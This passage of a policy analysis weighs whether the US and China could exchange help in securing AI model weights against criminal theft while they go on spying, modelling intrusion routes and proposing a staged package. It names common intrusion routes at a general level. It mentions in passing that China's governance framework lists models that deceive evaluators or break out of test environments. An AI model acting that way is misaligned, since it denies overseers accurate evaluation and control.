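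| Incident lessons and warnings | Low for the cause of a break-in, high for how staff noticed it | Low: each lesson closes one kind of gap | Almost nothing, unless B reports back | Low for a single lesson, high for a timely warning |
| Joint audits | Moderate: the checks show what worries A's specialists | Moderate to high: testers may find tools A's spies left | Little from a pass-or-fail test, nearly everything from a review of controls | Moderate to high: B learns its real gaps but has to fix them |
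| Hands-on hardening | High: B watches A's experts at work | High: engineers close holes that A's spies may use | Nearly everything about the system they repair | High: engineers make the repairs on the spot |

The ratings are rough, and careful design, such as setting a course in a fictional laboratory, can change some of them. A timely warning comes closest to giving high protection with little harm to A's interests, but A can send one only when it knows of a danger. Whether a trade makes sense therefore depends on how much the less harmful kinds of help would hinder criminals and how much they would hinder spies.

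### The case for a trade

Someone who thinks rivals can exchange security help without giving up espionage could argue as follows.

1. Criminals mostly break in through ordinary weaknesses, such as missing updates, stolen passwords and forgotten accounts.
2. Some help fixes these weaknesses and does little else.
3. The best intelligence services have other ways in, such as insiders and flaws that nobody else knows about.
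4. So each side can help protect the other's models from criminals and go on spying at slightly greater cost.

Nobody has published a count of how thieves get into AI laboratories, so the evidence about criminals comes from breaches at other organisations. Verizon, an American telecoms company that reviews thousands of data breaches each year, reported in 2025 that intruders started with stolen login details in 22 per cent of cases, a software flaw in 20 per cent and a deceptive message in 16 per cent. Stealing a frontier model is more ambitious than most of these crimes, and a gang with a buyer might plan for months or bribe an employee.

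AI tools also give weaker attackers methods that only states used to have. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen didn't claim that anybody had used either model against China. But if AI tools find flaws in bulk, as he expects, a gang with such a tool won't need to look for forgotten accounts. Basic repairs would still stop gangs without these tools, so the argument gets weaker as the tools spread but still partly holds.

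Help that fixes only the weaknesses criminals use is harder to find, since updates and two-person rules hinder A's spies too. How much a measure hinders an intruder depends more on what he wants to take than on who he is. RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour on outgoing data would make copying a large model hopelessly slow, but it would still let out nearly ten megabytes a day, or thousands of pages of plain text. The limit would hardly hinder a spy who wants to know what the laboratory is planning, especially since the plans are probably on other machines.

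A limit of this kind therefore does little to stop a service from reading a rival's documents but makes copying the rival's models much harder. As long as American laboratories lead, Chinese services have more reason than American ones to copy models, so Beijing might think the exchange favors Washington. But American laboratories have their own reasons to install such limits, and Chinese advice would speed them up only slightly, so China would lose most of this access even without a trade.

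The strongest objection is that spies use ordinary weaknesses too. Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, told a conference in 2016 that a patient attacker can get into any large network without using secret flaws, and that other methods are often easier and less risky. In late 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service got into senior Microsoft managers' email after guessing the password of an old test account that didn't ask for a second proof of identity.

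A spy service has good reasons to use simple methods such as guessing passwords, even if it has more advanced ones. Each use of a secret flaw risks exposing it, while the service loses almost nothing by guessing a password. Guessing also leaves the same traces a criminal would, so the victim may never learn that a state was responsible. If A helps B close these routes, A's spies have to use methods that take more resources and look more like the work of a state.

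A spy service also cannot count on always having insiders. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. An American service that lost its informants in China would depend more on hacking, and perhaps on the most routine kinds.

Top services may not always have other routes. Those that do would lose money, time and cover, but probably not the intelligence itself, while a service that relied mainly on bad passwords would lose the intelligence as well. Neither side knows how much the other relies on bad passwords, so each can suspect that it would lose more.

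### Ten routes into a rival's laboratories

Much depends on the mix of routes a spy service uses. Suppose A's service has ten routes to the information it wants from B's laboratories. Six use ordinary weaknesses: two servers missing a published update, a contractor's forgotten account, an administrator who logs in with only a password, a backup open to the whole office network, and a maintenance connection that nobody monitors. Three depend on insiders, and the last uses a secret flaw in the gateway that guards the model weights.

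Some routes will stop working even if A gives no help, because staff leave and engineers replace machines. Each of the six ordinary routes has a 50 per cent chance of still working in a year, and each of the other four has a 60 per cent chance. A needs only one working route, and if the routes fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.5⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 1 in 2,500.

A criminal gang is also trying to steal a model from B. It can use only the ordinary routes, and has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding through each one during the year. With six of them open, its chance of getting a model is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent.

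| Help from A | Routes it closes | A's chance of still having a way in after a year | Gang's chance of stealing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Over 99.9% | 26% |
| One incident lesson | The contractor's account | 99.9% | 23% |
| A published standard | The password-only login and one server | 99.8% | 19% |
| Basic training | The password-only login, the contractor's account and both servers | 99.4% | 10% |
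| A pass-or-fail test | Five ordinary routes and the secret flaw | 96.8% | 5% |
| Hands-on hardening | All six ordinary routes, the secret flaw and two insiders | 60% | 0% |

The test closes the secret route because the testers find a tool that A's spies left on the gateway. The engineers who do the hands-on work replace the gateway and require two people to approve any copying, so two of the insiders can no longer deliver anything.

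If a stolen model would hurt A as much as losing all its access for a year, A can compare the last two columns directly. Basic training reduces A's access by less than one percentage point and cuts the risk of theft by 17 points. The test reduces access by 3 points and risk by 21. Hands-on hardening removes the remaining risk, but A would refuse it because it would lose 40 points of access for a 26-point cut in risk.

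The result changes if A's service relies more on ordinary weaknesses. In the next table, the total is still ten routes, and the help closes all the ordinary ones and no others.

| Ordinary routes | Other routes | Access A loses (percentage points) | Fall in the gang's chance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 26 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 34 |
| 9 | 1 | 40 | 37 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

The help is no longer worthwhile when only one other route is left. With eight ordinary routes, it is still worthwhile unless A values a year's access at more than about twice the harm from a theft. The number of routes A loses matters less than whether it has two or three spare routes of a different kind.

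These sums include only what A gains from safer laboratories in B. In a trade, B also helps protect A's laboratories from gangs and, to some extent, from B's own spies. With nine ordinary routes, help from B worth just over three points would be enough to make the trade worthwhile for A.

The example makes the trade look better than it might be in some ways. Real routes don't fail independently, because an engineer who finds one intruder's tool will search for others, so ten routes may amount to only two or three independent ones. They may also lead to different laboratories, in which case one can't replace another. A gang with good AI tools might also find the secret flaw. If that gave it a 20 per cent chance of stealing the model, closing all six ordinary routes would cut its total chance only from 41 per cent to 20.

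A's negotiators couldn't do this calculation themselves, because its intelligence service won't tell them how many routes it has. Someone who knows about the operations would have to do it for them, much as officials from several agencies weigh whether to disclose software flaws under the American policy on vulnerabilities.

### Why cheap help may change little

A's intelligence service could protect its access by removing any advice that threatened it. But if A's spies use the open backup and A leaves backups out of its advice, the gang can keep using that backup too. B might also notice the omission and wonder why. A can avoid both problems by recommending an existing public list in full, without first checking it against its current operations. Its service would have to accept losing some of its access.

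Help that reveals little may also tell B nothing new. The security chief of a leading Chinese laboratory has probably read RAND's report already. Such help is valuable when the recipient lacks something simple. Soviet engineers in 1962 could use the idea of a coded lock, and Russian plants in the 1990s needed bricks and stronger doors. AI companies seldom lack such ideas or materials, so a joint recommendation or an account of a real theft would help mainly by persuading reluctant managers.

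Weight security also does nothing for published models. Almost all of China's models are open, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), by the technology policy specialists MacCarthy and Schonander. Their *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that open models have consistently trailed the best closed ones by a few months. If the gap stays that small, protecting a closed model from theft delays thieves by only those few months.

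A delay of a few months can still matter. An early theft of Mythos, for example, would have spoiled Anthropic's plan to let selected organisations repair flaws first. The delay would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, or if closed models pulled further ahead.

For models that companies do publish, Loke and Casper suggest a working group of technical experts from both countries, which might later agree on standards for high-risk open models. Anyone can download such a model and test whether it meets a standard, so neither government would have to trust the other or let inspectors in. The working group's most useful task might be to agree on which tests a model should pass before its developer publishes it, since nobody can recall it afterwards.

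Minor help has another benefit that isn't captured by counting routes. Security staff who have exchanged minor notes for several years know whom to call in an emergency and are more likely to believe what they hear. That might decide whether B acts on a warning that terrorists have bribed one of its administrators.

### What a package could contain

A package that both intelligence services could tolerate would start with help that exposes least and add the rest in stages.

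1. Both governments recommend the same public list of basic measures, up to RAND's level 3, including a limit on outgoing data. Each laboratory chooses its own equipment and keeps its settings secret.
2. Laboratories exchange short notes on the causes of break-ins after they have made repairs. The governments also agree to use their incident channel to report the theft of a dangerous model, without having to say how they know or where the copy is.
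3. Specialists who no longer guard secrets teach joint courses in an invented laboratory. They publish the syllabus beforehand and cover only criminals' methods.
4. Each side hires testers from an agreed list of companies to attack its own laboratories. It repairs what they find and tells the other side only when a laboratory passes.

Hands-on help would stay outside the package, except for emergencies under rules that the two sides had agreed beforehand.

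The package would leave out network maps, alarm settings and the names of people who can reach the weights. It would also exclude unrepaired flaws, methods for catching state hackers, the defences of levels 4 and 5, and anything about an intruder who may work for a government. Neither side would share model weights or AI tools that find flaws. Paul Triolo has called Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for Mythos.

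The stages are in this order because each exposes more than the one before and relies more on people who already know each other. Each is also useful by itself. If the two governments quarrel after the second stage, as they did over nuclear laboratories in 1999, the AI laboratories keep the repairs they have made.

Tests would come late partly because neither country yet requires its laboratories to admit outside evaluators. The latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The Chinese technology analyst Poe Zhao told the newspaper that China's current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Amodei has proposed such a role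 in the United States, but no law requires it. A government that doesn't make its companies admit independent evaluators will find it hard to make them admit testers approved by a rival.

The package also should not include a promise to stop spying on laboratories. Each side would go on catching the other's agents, and every arrest would count as a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how warships behaved near each other but did not forbid shadowing or collecting intelligence. The two navies kept reviewing it through most of the 1980s, when relations were often very bad. The agreement was easier to keep than a security package would be, because captains could see whether the other ship had turned away.

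The two governments would have to send the right people to negotiate any of this. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that at a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the American side was mostly technical and the Chinese side consisted of political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. A security exchange needs people who have guarded networks, which again raises the risk that the other side will recruit them.

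### How far American and Chinese analysts would go

Analysts in both countries mostly write about AI safety in general, and few mention the security of model weights. One official, Scott Bessent, came close after the Beijing summit in May 2026. Before the two governments had settled an agenda, he said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". That could mean guarding the weights or only refusing dangerous customers. By September, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he was describing possible talks on a broader subject, the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups.

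MacCarthy and Schonander want government experts to keep exchanging methods for assessing and reducing AI risks, including ways to "harden attack surfaces" (leave intruders fewer places to attack). But they reject bargaining, and think neither side should do something only because the other does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this approach "parallel". Rejecting bargains need not prevent security help. In the invented example, A gains by training B's staff even if B does nothing in return, so A would need a bargain only if its spy service relied heavily on ordinary weaknesses.

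Triolo would go further and have the two governments define red lines on several dangers, including model theft and use by non-state groups. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too much to hope for in the next phase, and would wait until the two sides have built a minimum of trust. Agreeing when to report a theft seems easier than agreeing how to respond to one, so Triolo's list might be realistic if "red line" meant only the point at which one government has to call the other.

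Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed official channels for discussing AI risks, voluntary safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about misuse and incidents. The guidelines and limited incident reports are close to the first two stages of the package, although Chan was not writing about weight security.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, gives the clearest Chinese statement of what cooperation can leave out. *China Proposes to the US a Common Language for AI Risk*, a Korean report by Choi, summarises his argument, which the *South China Morning Post* had reported. Liu said the two countries need a common vocabulary so that officials, companies and researchers agree, for example, on which model behaviour counts as a security incident. He said they don't need the same industrial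 policy and don't need to share core technology or model parameters (weights).

As Liu pointed out, no stage of the package requires either side to show the other its weights. Each side could still fear exposing how its laboratories guard them, which Liu did not address in Choi's account. He also wanted mature AI safety techniques to become public goods, and published guidance suits that aim well. He wanted American companies to lead in disclosing risks because most of their best models are closed. An American official might suspect that a think tank linked to China's intelligence service has its own reasons to ask for such disclosure.

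Li Yan, who directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the same think tank, expects cooperation to start with managing risks. In a Chinese essay, *The China-US AI Contest*, Li suggests that the two countries notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios. They could also learn from each other's best practices, in Li's view, because China is ahead in governing algorithms and AI agents, while the United States has experience in deploying frontier models safely and in sharing information between government and companies. An exchange of incident notes would draw on this American experience with information sharing.

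Some observers doubt that anything beyond the alert channel will follow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

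Official statements give the sceptics some support. Bessent said in November that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan reads American policy as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping America's technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A Chinese official who agrees with Cui may suspect that American security advice is meant to slow Chinese laboratories, and some good security advice does slow them.

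McGuire's doubt applies most strongly to joint courses and tests, which need visas, budgets and political cover. The first stage needs much less. The American standards body NIST and its Chinese counterpart TC260 could separately publish the same basic recommendations for laboratories in their own countries, without their governments signing anything.
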